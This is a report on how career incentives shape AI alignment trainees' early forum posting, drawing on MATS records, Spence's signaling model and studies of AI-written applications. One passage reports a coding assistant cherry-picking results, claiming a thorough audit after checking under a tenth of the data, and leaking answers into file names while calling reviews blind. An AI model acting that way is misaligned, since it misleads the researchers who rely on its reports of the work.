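# Career incentives and the early posting of alignment research by trainees

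## What do alignment trainees post, and what are they competing for?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend and to keep very capable ones from doing catastrophic harm. The usual way into the field is now a training fellowship, typically a few months long, that pays a stipend and pairs each participant with an experienced researcher. Programs call their participants scholars, fellows or residents; this report calls them all trainees. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), an overview of the field's hiring needs, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical fellowships in 2026.

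Most of what is known about trainees comes from MATS because it is the largest program with published records. It began in late 2021 as ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and is now called Machine Alignment, Transparency, and Security. MATS counted 631 alumni when it opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort. Among AI companies, Anthropic has a Fellows Program, and OpenAI scheduled a pilot Safety Fellowship for September 2026 to February 2027.

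Trainees post much of their writing on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. LessWrong is a public forum where readers comment on posts and vote them up or down. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site for technical alignment work, with restricted membership, and its posts also appear on LessWrong. Neither site requires peer review before posting. MATS recommends both to applicants as places to share ideas and get feedback.

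A preliminary post is a public write-up of results from a project that its authors consider unfinished. A famous example is "SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)", which Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins posted on LessWrong on 5 February 2023 about their work at MATS. They had found odd strings, including the one in the title, that OpenAI's GPT models could not repeat. The models instead replied with evasions, unrelated words or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins had only a partial explanation, and within days they published a second post with technical details and newer findings. LessWrong's *MATS Program* page, which collects posts connected with the program, shows 679 points and 208 comments for the first post. Other posts draw far less attention. "Project proposal: Testing the IBP definition of agent", from August 2022, describes a project still at the planning stage and has 21 points.

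Some trainees publish their work outside forums. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes a project from the Anthropic Fellows Program. It was published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, so a count of forum posts would not include it.

### From application to the next job

Evaluators, the people who decide on a trainee's next step, are involved before the program starts. For the summer 2026 cohort at MATS, applicants first described their background, experience and motivation, and a language model screened out those clearly below a minimum bar. Language models then scored the rest against rubrics. In empirical research, the largest track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. The higher scorers applied to particular mentors, who set work tests or held interviews and ranked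 the people they wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the mentors' stage, 189 were ranked by at least one mentor and 126 got offers.

Applying takes a lot of time. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged about 22 hours on one MATS application, 13 of them on the forms for individual mentors. The application also required two references, and it ended without an offer. The selection is still noisy. According to MATS (2026), the contents of applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort.

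MATS advises applicants to publish blog posts and share their findings publicly "to build a track record and cultivate strong references", so people are encouraged to post before they have a mentor or a project. This advice is not proof that a post has ever changed an admission decision.

The main phase of MATS lasts 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists two requirements, a research plan midway through and a presentation at a closing symposium. Trainees don't have to post their work publicly. All 87 trainees contributed to the poster session at the winter 2026 symposium.

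Trainees next compete for the extension, a further 6 to 12 months of funded research. At the current stipend of $7,680 a month, it pays a trainee roughly $46,000 to $92,000, not counting compute. MATS said in January 2026 that it awards extensions based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the two pieces of work from the main phase. The extension typically starts about two weeks after the main phase ends, so MATS has to base its decision on the work that exists by then.

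Most trainees have little finished research to post by the end of the 10-week main phase. In its review of the spring 2024 extension, MATS reported that trainees felt they had only begun to build momentum during the main phase and were a long way from publishable results. Many said the extension was often the only place where they produced legible work, meaning work whose merit an outsider can judge quickly. Almost anything a trainee posts before the extension decision will therefore be preliminary, whether the trainee wants to impress someone, wants comments, or just likes writing things up, so the fact that a post is preliminary is weak evidence of motive.

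After the extension, most of the people evaluating a trainee have never watched them work. They are hiring teams at AI companies and safety organizations, grantmakers who fund independent research, and PhD admissions committees. They can ask the trainee's mentor (the supervising researcher) for a reference, set their own test, or read the trainee's public work. Alumni seem well aware that these things count. When MATS asked alumni in late 2025 how the program had helped them, 30 named a stronger résumé and 21 named a reference from their mentor, compared with 32 who named research or technical skill.

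The outcome of the last step varies a lot. Of the 18 spring 2024 trainees who answered a follow-up about five months after their extension, six were doing independent research, four were in PhD programs and three had no paid position. Most of the cohort had aimed for a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most capable models, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did. That sample is tiny and dates from 2024. MATS's latest figures show that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. In August 2026 MATS also opened applications for a new Residency of 6 to 24 months for experienced researchers, with one track open to alumni who temporarily cannot join a frontier lab.

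### How scarce the places are

Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS, gave its acceptance rates in the comments on the essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. The 4.3% figure counts everyone who entered the first stage; among people who completed all the stages, the rate was about 7%. These two ways of counting probably explain why MATS now quotes applicants a rate of "about 4–7%".

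MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and MATS's *Summer 2025* page gives a cohort of 98, or 6.7% of applicants. Roughly comparable figures for summer 2026 are 126 offers to 2,203 applicants, or 5.7%. Entry became far harder between 2022 and 2025, then slightly harder in 2026 because applications grew by half while places grew by less than a third. Other programs may be even more selective. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, though this rests on its author's unpublished research.

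A low acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that the most talented people get in. One critic in the discussion with Kidd argued that as more people want the places, more of them work on looking good to the selectors, which makes every way of judging talent noisier. Kidd replied that mentor ratings, job placements and coding-test scores had all risen. The critic suspected that the newer mentors simply wanted machine-learning skill and were getting it. Neither had data that could settle the question.

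The extension is much less selective. MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants in spring 2024 and now accepts more than 80%. About 75% of all trainees go on to the extension, which at an 80% acceptance rate implies that nearly everyone applies, so the high rate doesn't seem to come from weaker trainees staying away. A trainee in week ten of the main phase therefore has a lot of money at stake but a fairly good chance of being accepted. If fear of rejection leads people to post early, its effect should be strongest before admission and again near the end of the extension, when trainees start looking for jobs.

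The evidence on jobs is rougher. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026), an unsigned project on a personal GitHub page, covers the 69 jobs that eight AI safety organizations had open on 17 June 2026. Only 6% of them (about four jobs) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles.

The 6% depends heavily on the method. Under the rules in AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026), a job counts as open to early-career people if its title includes a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if its description asks for two years of experience or less. A plain "Research Engineer" job with no stated minimum counts as unspecified. Close to half of the jobs seem to fall into that group, and a strong trainee might well get some of them. Only 11 of the 69 jobs list a minimum, with a median of four years. The sample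 is also lopsided. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows 24 jobs from Goodfire and none from Redwood Research or GovAI, which had no feed that the software could read. The sample also includes operations and management jobs. The 6% is more safely read as the share of advertised jobs explicitly open to juniors on one day in June than as a trainee's odds of finding work.

The direction is probably right, though. In *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a large job board, found fewer openings for entry-level and senior people than for those in between, and told beginners that they would likely have to build up experience first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes the shortage of junior jobs to a shortage of senior researchers. New hires need supervision, and organizations without enough people to provide it choose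 candidates who need little.

### How much trainees publish

Most trainees publish something, and at least in the early years they did so most often on forums. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran up to summer 2023, and 72 (46%) replied. Of those respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common form was a LessWrong post, at 45%, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all respondents or only of those who had published. One respondent wanted to start with quick projects that connected to other people's work, to avoid writing something that would get some upvotes and then be forgotten.

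MATS reported that about 75% of trainees in its spring 2024 extension had published in some form, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. The share with a peer-reviewed paper is less clear, because MATS gives it as 57% of the whole cohort in one place and 57% of those who had published anything in another. The second version would be about 43% of the cohort.

Newer counts mostly cover papers. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a tracker of alumni's papers and citations. In the cohorts from winter 2023–24 through 2025, 203 of 295 alumni (69%) had at least one entry. In the winter 2026 cohort, 12 of 87 alumni did after about six months. In the late-2025 alumni survey, 68 of 106 people (64%) reported a publication. The tracker appears to omit forum posts, so the 45% from 2024 is still the latest figure for forum posts.

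The tracker also separates trainees who took the extension from those who stopped after the main phase. Over the same cohorts, 134 of the 179 who took it (75%) had a publication, compared with 69 of the 116 who did not (59%). Some of that gap must come from selection, since mentors endorse the people who are doing well. But the gap also fits what trainees said about needing the extra months to finish.

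These numbers probably make the program look better than it is. People with something to show are more willing to answer a survey, and MATS itself warns that the late-2025 one skews toward successful alumni. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* notes that the 2024 survey had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the same people would have published without MATS. A more basic gap is that nobody has measured how much of the trainees' large output is preliminary. None of the counts records how far along a project was when the trainee posted, or whether its authors considered it finished.

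### Three claims in one

People who worry that career incentives drive early posting are usually making three claims at once.

1. **Evaluators reward preliminary posts.** A hiring team or a grantmaker thinks better of a trainee because of the post. In the language of economics the post is then a signal, an observable action from which an evaluator infers ability that cannot be seen directly.
2. **Trainees post for that reason.** Without the hope of an extension, a job or a PhD place, they would have posted later, or differently, or not at all.
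3. **The research is worse for it.** The work goes up premature, before checks that were feasible and could have changed the main claim, or it is showy, with a presentation that makes the result look stronger or more important than the evidence supports.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Evaluators might reward posts that trainees write only to get comments. Trainees might post to impress evaluators who never look at the posts, and a line of advice on an application page would be enough to start that habit. The first two claims could both be true without the third if evaluators are good at spotting weak work and a careless post hurts its author more than not posting. Trainees who aren't thinking about their careers can also post too soon, out of excitement or inexperience, and changing what evaluators reward would then do little to slow them down.

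## How can a post show ability, and does it still when AI can write it?

An evaluator who has never worked with a trainee can't see how able they are, and can't rely on the trainee's own word, since a weak researcher would also claim to be able. A post helps the evaluator judge ability only if strong trainees find it easier to write than weak ones do. Economists have a standard model of when such an action conveys ability, and it also predicts what goes wrong when everyone can do it easily.

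### Spence's model

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) compares hiring to buying a lottery ticket, because the employer pays before learning what the worker can do. But the employer sees some things that applicants chose to acquire, such as education, and knows how earlier hires with the same education turned out.

In Spence's example, workers in one group are worth 1 to the employer and workers in the other are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting time and drudgery as well as money. The education teaches them nothing the employer can use.

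The employer starts by guessing that anyone with at least y* units of education is worth 2 and anyone with less is worth 1, and sets wages to match. Schooling beyond y* doesn't raise the wage, and neither does schooling short of it, so each worker gets either exactly y* or none. A less productive worker gets none if 1 is more than 2 − y*, which holds when y* is above 1. A more productive worker gets y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, which holds when y* is below 2. Any y* between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the two groups perfectly. New hires turn out as the employer expected, so the employer keeps the guess and offers the next applicants the same wages. Economists call this a separating equilibrium.

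The separating condition is that the reward for being thought able justifies the effort an able person needs to send the signal, but not the greater effort a less able person would need. If the reward is too small, nobody will send the signal, and if it is too large, everybody will.

A signal can show ability only if it is easier for abler people to produce, but that isn't sufficient. Suppose education came only in blocks of one unit or three. One unit would take too little effort to deter the less productive workers, and three would take more effort than the gain was worth to the more productive ones. The employer couldn't tell the two groups apart by their education, even though education was still easier for the more productive workers.

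Spence noted that people in the model need not intend to signal when they get an education, as long as they respond to its rewards. A trainee who posts because successful researchers seem to, and who has never thought about hiring teams, may still be responding to the reward.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an able trainee needs three weeks to produce a credible post, and a weaker one needs nine because more of their attempts fail before they get a result that holds up. Suppose also that either would work for up to six weeks to be thought able.

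| | Able trainee | Weaker trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a post without AI | 3 weeks | 9 weeks |
| Net gain if evaluators take it as proof of ability | +3 weeks | −3 weeks |
| Cost of a post with AI | half a week | 1 week |
| Net gain if evaluators still take it as proof | +5½ weeks | +5 weeks |

Without AI, only able trainees post, so an evaluator can safely treat a post as proof of ability. When AI lets weaker trainees post too, evaluators will eventually notice that people with posts are no better than average and stop treating a post as proof. Trainees still have reason to post, though. Suppose half of all trainees are able, and being thought average rather than weak is worth three weeks of work. If evaluators assume that anyone without a post is weak, a weaker trainee still gains by spending one week on a post, and an able trainee gains slightly more. So everyone posts, even though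 the posts no longer show who is able.

This is a pooling equilibrium, in which, as Spence writes, "there can be stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". David Autor, in the lecture note *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, calls such an equilibrium slightly strange because the model leaves open what employers would do if they met people without the signal and found them just as productive. As long as every trainee posts, evaluators never find out whether someone without a post would be just as productive.

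Other outcomes besides pooling are possible. Evaluators could ignore posts altogether, and then nobody would write one for the sake of a career. They could also expect larger projects. If the time needed rises in proportion to the work, a project seven times as large would take the able trainee three and a half weeks and the weaker one seven. Only the able trainee would then find it worth doing, so a post would prove ability again, though that trainee would have to work slightly longer than before AI. Much depends on whether AI leaves a gap between strong and weak researchers on harder projects, and whether evaluators can tell a harder project from an easier one made to look hard.

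### Showing ability and doing something useful

In Spence's example that extra effort would be pure waste because the education is useless, but research is usually useful. Autor sets Spence's model beside the older view that schooling makes people more productive. Educated workers earn more on both views, so we can't tell from the higher wage which is right. Likewise, if a lab hires someone after reading their post, the lab may have inferred that the author is talented, or the author may have learned something valuable by doing the work.

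A single post can both inform other researchers and show its authors' ability. The post on SolidGoldMagikarp described a real oddity in GPT models and showed that its authors could find one. Spence allowed that signals can be useful in themselves, but if something is useful enough relative to the effort and money it takes, everyone will do it, and it may stop working as a signal. Almost any trainee might find comments from good researchers worth a week of writing. If so, evaluators would learn little from the fact that someone posted and would have to judge what is in the post.

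In *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), Neel Nanda explains what counts in a research write-up. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of AI models, and also mentors at MATS. Applicants to Nanda's group spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and write up what they learned. The ideal write-up sets out a hypothesis, gathers evidence for and against it, and teaches Nanda something new. Nanda looks for clear writing, skepticism, truth-seeking and "taste", meaning the ability to pick interesting problems and make good decisions while working on them. A reader can see much of this in the write-up, including whether the author admits what the evidence doesn't support.

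A post reveals much less about who supplied these qualities. Nanda describes a supervisor's main role as lending trainees research taste, by helping them choose a problem, abandon a dead end or design a cleaner experiment. These are some of the qualities an evaluator would most like to infer from the post. Trainees in Nanda's group also work in pairs, so even the part that isn't the mentor's is the work of two people. An application task done alone avoids most of this confusion.

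Failed runs are also easy to leave out. In May 2026, a trainee who had attended MATS from January to March published a detailed account of the experience. The team spent about five of the twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments, many of which they dropped at weekly meetings with their mentors. MATS budgeted $1,000 a week per trainee for computing. The trainee and a teammate asked for $3,000 more, and a few people training models by reinforcement learning spent over $40,000 in three months. The trainee wanted papers to state how much computing they had used, including for early experiments. Without that figure, a reader can't easily tell a sharp researcher from a well-funded one who tried many things and wrote up the one that worked.

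### What happened when writing became cheap

Nobody has measured how AI changed what evaluators infer from alignment posts. The closest evidence comes from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for small jobs and attach a short written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on the site. They had a language model score how well each proposal fitted the job, and they used click data to see how long the worker had spent on the proposal.

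Before language models came into wide use, proposals worked much as Spence's model predicts. Workers who put in more effort sent better-tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. Tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better helped a worker with employers as much as cutting the bid by $26, on a site where the bids studied ran from $30 to $250. Once the models were in wide use, employers cared far less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

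Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate the extreme case using data from before AI, and they don't measure who actually lost work.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the site's introduction of its AI tool in April 2023, using 5.8 million bids. The people whose letters had been least tailored gained the most from the tool, which narrowed the differences between applicants. The correlation between tailoring and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which, so people who still wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of doing so. Employers relied more on the site's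 reputation scores, which summarize past work. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favor established workers over newcomers. They found no change in overall hiring or job completion, at least in the first five months, so the harm may be mainly in who gets the work.

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) use a theoretical model to show that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease screening mistakes. It might decrease them if abler people got much more out of the tools. In their experiments on business pitches and job applications, though, AI access made screening worse on average. AI made the pitches better but more alike, and the lost information was equivalent to a 4% to 9% rise in errors about candidates' expertise. Evaluators wanted 6% to 9% more of other, more expensive evidence, such as background investigations.

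The effect also depends on which part of the text AI improves. In *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved weaker applicants' cover letters most, but mainly in standardized passages that mattered little to recruiters, so those applicants got no extra interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more than before.

All of this concerns short pieces of self-promotion, which consist almost entirely of claims about the writer. A research post also reports experiments, and better prose can't make an experiment succeed. AI writing alone should therefore weaken posts as evidence of ability less than it weakened freelancers' proposals. That protection weakens if AI also runs the experiments.

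### The new rules on AI-written text

The training program MATS ran the written answers from its summer 2026 applications through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. According to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, 772 of the 2,104 applicants it checked (37%) had at least one strongly flagged answer. The most widely answered question was about applicants' theory of change, meaning how they expect research to reduce the risks from AI. Of the applicants whose answer to it looked human, 9.7% were ranked by at least one mentor, compared with 5.1% of those whose answer Pangram flagged.

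The flags were a poor guide to individual applicants, even though that gap looks large. On a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction, an applicant's highest Pangram score rated 0.57 for predicting whether a mentor would rank them. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers were marking AI text down or the people who used it had weaker applications. Pangram also makes mistakes, and MATS says it is likely to wrongly flag non-native speakers who use AI only for editing.

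MATS's analysis recommended a more explicit policy. Under the current one, set out in MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, applicants for winter 2027 may not use language models to write any part of their application unless a form or test expressly allows it, and MATS may disqualify those who do. Nanda, by contrast, strongly recommended using AI for the research task in 2025, including the writing, but rejected anything that read like "LLM slop". Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) asks candidates to write a first draft themselves and then refine it with AI, and bars AI from take-home tests and live interviews unless the company says otherwise.

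Evaluators who ban AI want the prose to show how the applicant thinks, while Nanda wanted to know how well someone would do research with the tools they would really use, so a ban would make the test less realistic. Both approaches are reasonable, but a trainee's public post usually comes with no rule about AI use, and an evaluator who finds it later has to guess how the trainee worked.

LessWrong's moderators tell new users that a first post is something like a job application, so the site has its own reason to care who wrote it. Its 2025 policy barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text and asked established users to add significant value of their own to any they used. The guideline for established users was at least one minute of work per 50 words, or 20 minutes for a 1,000-word post. That takes some effort, but a weak researcher can put in the time as easily as a strong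 one.

In 2026 LessWrong replaced the guideline with labels. Authors must put AI output in a marked block or section, including text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised, and text that a model wrote and a person edited. The site automatically rejects posts, now including those by established users, if their unlabeled text scores too high on an AI detector. The moderators' main argument is about testimony. Readers want to be able to ask an author why they are so confident of a claim, and an author who didn't write the sentence may discover that they aren't confident of it. One commenter made an argument closer to Spence's, that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work" and AI greatly reduces the work.

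Nanda had dictated several popular posts and had a model clean them up. In the comments, Nanda objected that these posts would need labels that readers would take to mean "slop". The moderators answered that the posts were fine and that the site's detector would not have flagged them. But they refused to let authors decide for themselves whether they stood behind every sentence, because even well-regarded users had often judged this wrongly.

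*Wholly AI generated posts should not be allowed on the EA*, from the Effective Altruism Forum, a related discussion site, raises a similar worry about effort. It includes the argument that posts used to take much longer to write than to read, so readers could assume some effort and give a stranger's post a chance. With AI-generated posts, readers can no longer assume effort, and good ideas from newcomers become harder to notice.

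LessWrong's rules on AI output cover a post's prose but not the research behind it. Code doesn't count as AI output, and neither does a human-written argument that an author developed with AI help. One commenter thought this was backward, and cared more about whether a model had supplied the facts than whether it had written the words. Another pointed to a post on solar storms, researched with AI, that the moderators had highlighted. An expert had since judged its plasma physics "mostly wrong". The moderator who replied still thought the main thesis was sound but conceded that the post probably had more errors than it should have.

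### What remains costly to fake

The trainee who described MATS in 2026 relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for all coding, and found that it wrote working code very quickly but was much worse at scientific practice. It cherry-picked results and dismissed unfavorable ones as noise. When asked to check every response in a dataset, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of them and wrote as though it had done a thorough audit. When asked to set up blind reviews, in which other AI agents had to guess what behavior a dataset displayed, it frequently put the answer in the name of the file it gave them, then reported that the review was blind.

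This is one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, not other companies' models, and newer models may well do better. But it shows a problem that a ban on AI prose can't solve, because a trainee could write every word of a post themselves, say in good faith that they had run a blind review, and be wrong. That claim used to be decent evidence of care, because the author normally had to do the review to describe it. The trainee also tried supervising four serious experiments at once and found critical logical flaws in all of them. With AI, running an experiment took much less effort than keeping track of whether it made sense.

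Fluent prose, polished charts and a general paragraph about limitations are therefore now weak evidence of ability. A specific limitation, such as a named test that failed, reported with its data, is better evidence because the author must at least have run the test and understood why it matters. Published code and data also help, but mostly when somebody reruns the code. If evaluators never check, a weak trainee can publish broken code as easily as a strong one can publish code that works.

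Human judgment may still show in text drafted by AI. On Freelancer.com, Cui and colleagues found that the same worker got more job offers with AI-written cover letters they had spent longer editing. An increase of one standard deviation in editing time was associated with a rise in the offer rate equal to about two thirds of its average. Workers may have edited more when they thought they were likely to get the job, so this doesn't prove that editing led to the extra offers.

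Live questioning is harder to get around. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, by someone who won a place for autumn 2026, describes a 25-minute interview in which the applicant presented a paper they had received the day before and then discussed their research interests. They believed their written essay was the main reason they got the interview, but they were "caught a bit flat-footed" when the interviewer brought it up, and wished they had spent more time reviewing it. AI has made such an essay easier to write but not to defend. In Spence's terms, defending it can still signal ability, because it should be much easier for someone who did the thinking. The same could hold for a post if an evaluator takes the time to ask about it.

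Time may also help distinguish strong posts from weak ones. Spence's model is about people who enter the market so rarely that they don't invest in a reputation for honest signaling. Trainees are only partly like that, because their posts stay online under their names in a field where many people know one another. If a weak result is more likely to be proved wrong later, posting it puts the trainee's reputation at risk, and AI doesn't remove that risk. This works only if other researchers check the result and evaluators hear about it. Otherwise, evaluators may turn to track records, as Freelancer.com's employers did. For a trainee, that probably means a reference from a known researcher, and MATS found that references from AI safety organizations were the type most strongly linked to selection. Trainees with no such contact stand to lose the most, because a good post was once their best way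 to get noticed.

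## What decides extension funding and research grants?

When MATS decides who gets an extension, it can ask a mentor who has watched the trainee work for two or three months, which hiring teams can rarely do. MATS has required the mentor's endorsement since at least 2024. The other requirements have changed, mostly in ways that reduce how much a public post can affect the decision.

In spring 2024 a trainee also needed outside money and a strong research plan. MATS had alumni and contractors grade the plans. The money generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on reducing catastrophic risks, or from Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. MATS didn't explain why 14 of the 50 applicants didn't get an extension, so some may have had their mentor's support but failed to find a funder.

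Trainees who needed an outside grant had to persuade strangers early on. In 2025, MATS was still telling applicants that they would have to secure this funding midway through the program, around week six of twelve. By then, a trainee would have had a plan and perhaps some early results. If competition for extensions pushed trainees to publish half-finished work, it was probably under these rules. But MATS also wrote that likely funders would ask for the mentor's endorsement and "usually defer to their judgment", so a grantmaker who didn't know the trainee could rely on the mentor.

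By January 2026, MATS was offering a fully funded extension and no longer listed an outside grant among the criteria. The remaining criteria were the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the trainee's work, which in the past was a research plan and a poster.

### Where a public post could still help

A trainee can meet every criterion MATS has published for the extension without posting anything. This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest career explanation for early posting, which is that the extension requires it. A post can still help indirectly.

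A post might influence these decisions through the trainee's mentor. MATS tells trainees to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, who should learn little from a post about a project they already supervise. But a good reception might still improve the mentor's general opinion of the trainee, which seems to matter a lot. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the program's records, found that mentors' ratings of four separate qualities mostly rose and fell together, with a single overall factor explaining 60% to 70% of the variation. The analysis calls this a halo effect, meaning that an overall impression affects the rating of each quality. If a popular post improves that impression, it could also raise the mentor's opinion of the trainee's technical skill. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

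Comments on a post can also improve the work under review. If a reader spots a flaw in week eight, the trainee has time to fix it before the symposium. The post then helps the trainee's career by making the research better, and it would help just as much if no evaluator saw the post.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS says it bases its decision on a strong research project, the mentor's endorsement and "other supplementary information available". MATS doesn't say what that information is, but it could include a public post, a research manager's notes or the trainee's conduct during the program.

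Posting can also undermine the blind review. Posts usually carry their authors' names, and a reviewer who has read one may recognize the project in an anonymous plan or poster. This seems quite possible if MATS still uses alumni as reviewers, since they are likely to read the forums where trainees post. Recognition would help a trainee if the post was well received and could hurt if it drew sharp criticism.

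All of these routes seem weak next to the endorsement itself, and most trainees don't need the extra help, since MATS accepts about four in five of those who apply for the extension. Alumni of the spring 2024 extension advised their successors to publish and build a good reputation, but they were addressing people who would already have won the extension, and they had later opportunities in mind.

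### Do the graded plans track quality?

If blind reviewers could reliably pick out the best research, a trainee with a spare week would do better to spend it on the plan than on a post. The available evidence is not encouraging about the plans. It comes from *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, which compares reviewers' scores for the plans with mentors' ratings and with later publications. (SRP and FRP are MATS's abbreviations for the research plan in different cohorts.)

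This analysis is one of 31 in a collection dated 10 May 2026, which has no named author and is not on MATS's own website. The collection also includes the analyses of how many applicants reached each stage and of AI-written text in applications. It looks like internal work, because it uses mentor evaluations and application files that only MATS would normally hold and includes recommendations for the autumn 2026 selection. The figures are probably sound, but it isn't clear that MATS as an organization endorses the interpretation.

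The analysis uses rank correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean that trainees were in the same order whether ranked by plan score or by mentors' ratings, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Cohort | Plan score and mentor's rating | Plan score and having any publication |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 0.23 (72 people) | 0.08 (76 people) |
| Summer 2025 | 0.11 (98 people) | −0.03 (100 people) |
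| Winter 2026 | 0.06 (86 people) | 0.04 (87 people) |

These numbers are low. If you picked two trainees at random from the winter 2024–25 cohort, which had the best result, the one with the higher plan score would also have the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For winter 2026, the figure would be about 52%.

The correlation with mentors' ratings seems to have been weak in all three cohorts. The analysis describes it as decreasing, but the decrease may well be noise. With fewer than 100 people in each cohort, chance alone could move any of these correlations by about 0.2 in either direction. MATS also changed the scoring rubric between cohorts, so the three correlations don't measure quite the same thing.

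The publication figures are a poorer test. The tracker behind them appears to omit forum posts, so a plan that led to an excellent post would look like a failure. The tracker also has few entries for the winter 2026 cohort, so there is little for a plan score to predict. Results for the number of publications per person were similar, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.04.

Several things could explain the weak link with mentors' ratings. One criterion in the newest rubric is how far a project would reduce the risks from AI, and a trainee can propose an important project and then carry it out badly. Small samples add noise. Mentors and reviewers might also both be right about different things, since a reviewer sees one document and a mentor sees months of work. Finally, MATS had already selected these trainees from a large pool, which usually shrinks correlations because the weakest candidates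 are missing.

The analysis treats mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure and advises MATS to keep the plans mainly because writing one makes trainees think ahead. That seems reasonable, though mentors' ratings are also imperfect because of the halo effect. There is no similar comparison for the posters, which come later and show actual results, so the blind review as a whole may work better than the plan scores suggest.

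A noisy plan score makes the mentor's opinion even more important for a trainee. Some trainees might post early to guard against a low score, since they can't predict how a reviewer will score their plan, but MATS's stated criteria give them little reason to expect that posting will help.

### How other programs decide

Other programs publish less about their extensions, but what they publish looks similar. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, offers up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace "for strong projects". It accepted about 90% of extension applicants in the cohort before summer 2026, while it typically admits about 3% of applicants to the fellowship. Blog posts are a common output at Pivotal, but it doesn't say that an extension depends on one.

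Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, based in Berkeley, gives no criteria for extensions. In its timeline for the January 2026 cohort, the extension starts on 31 March, the day the main program ends, so the decision presumably comes while the research is still under way.

In small programs the mentor may decide. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes a three-month fellowship. The organizer, who was also the mentor, extended it by four months because it had gone well. Something similar can happen in MATS, where the group of mentors from Anthropic says its trainees frequently receive funding and continued mentorship after the program to complete their projects, which usually end in a paper with the trainee as first or joint first author. A mentor who wants a finished paper has a reason to keep a good trainee even if nothing has appeared on a forum.

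### What grantmakers ask of individuals

Trainees who don't get an extension, or who finish one without a job, can apply for their own grant. The evaluator may again be a stranger, so a public post is more obviously useful than it is for an extension.

The clearest case is BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants*, which pay people $20,000 to $200,000 to move full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot, best known for its AI safety courses, has awarded 84 of these grants totaling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. It wants evidence that applicants are "already moving", and its examples include research and writing. It also asks for links to their strongest relevant work. For promising applications, BlueDot may read the work sample, consult an expert or contact a reference, and it interviews some applicants before deciding.

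A trainee with a decent post can fill in that form easily. One who has spent the same months on a careful project with nothing yet to show is at a disadvantage, especially as BlueDot asks for recent evidence and aims to decide in about two weeks. But having work to show helps much more than having posted it, because the work only has to be accessible to BlueDot. A link to a shared draft or a code repository would probably be enough, and applicants without a sample can explain what other evidence BlueDot should consider.

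BlueDot also makes Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, which take about 15 minutes to apply for and five days to decide. It has made 1,362 of these, averaging a little over $3,000. Applicants need a worthwhile direction, a clear use for the money and some evidence that they can make progress. At that speed a reviewer can't examine an experiment in much depth, so work that is quick to judge should have an advantage. The grants are small, though, so the funder loses little if a trainee's first one goes badly.

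Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* puts much less emphasis on past output. Applicants must submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a short budget, a résumé of no more than two pages and any academic transcripts, and answer a few other questions on the form. Publications and references aren't required. Applicants could list a post on the résumé, and Coefficient Giving can ask for more information or a brief interview. In May 2026 it began evaluating applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks while keeping the final decision, so applications in that period may have been judged by a mix of both organizations' expectations.

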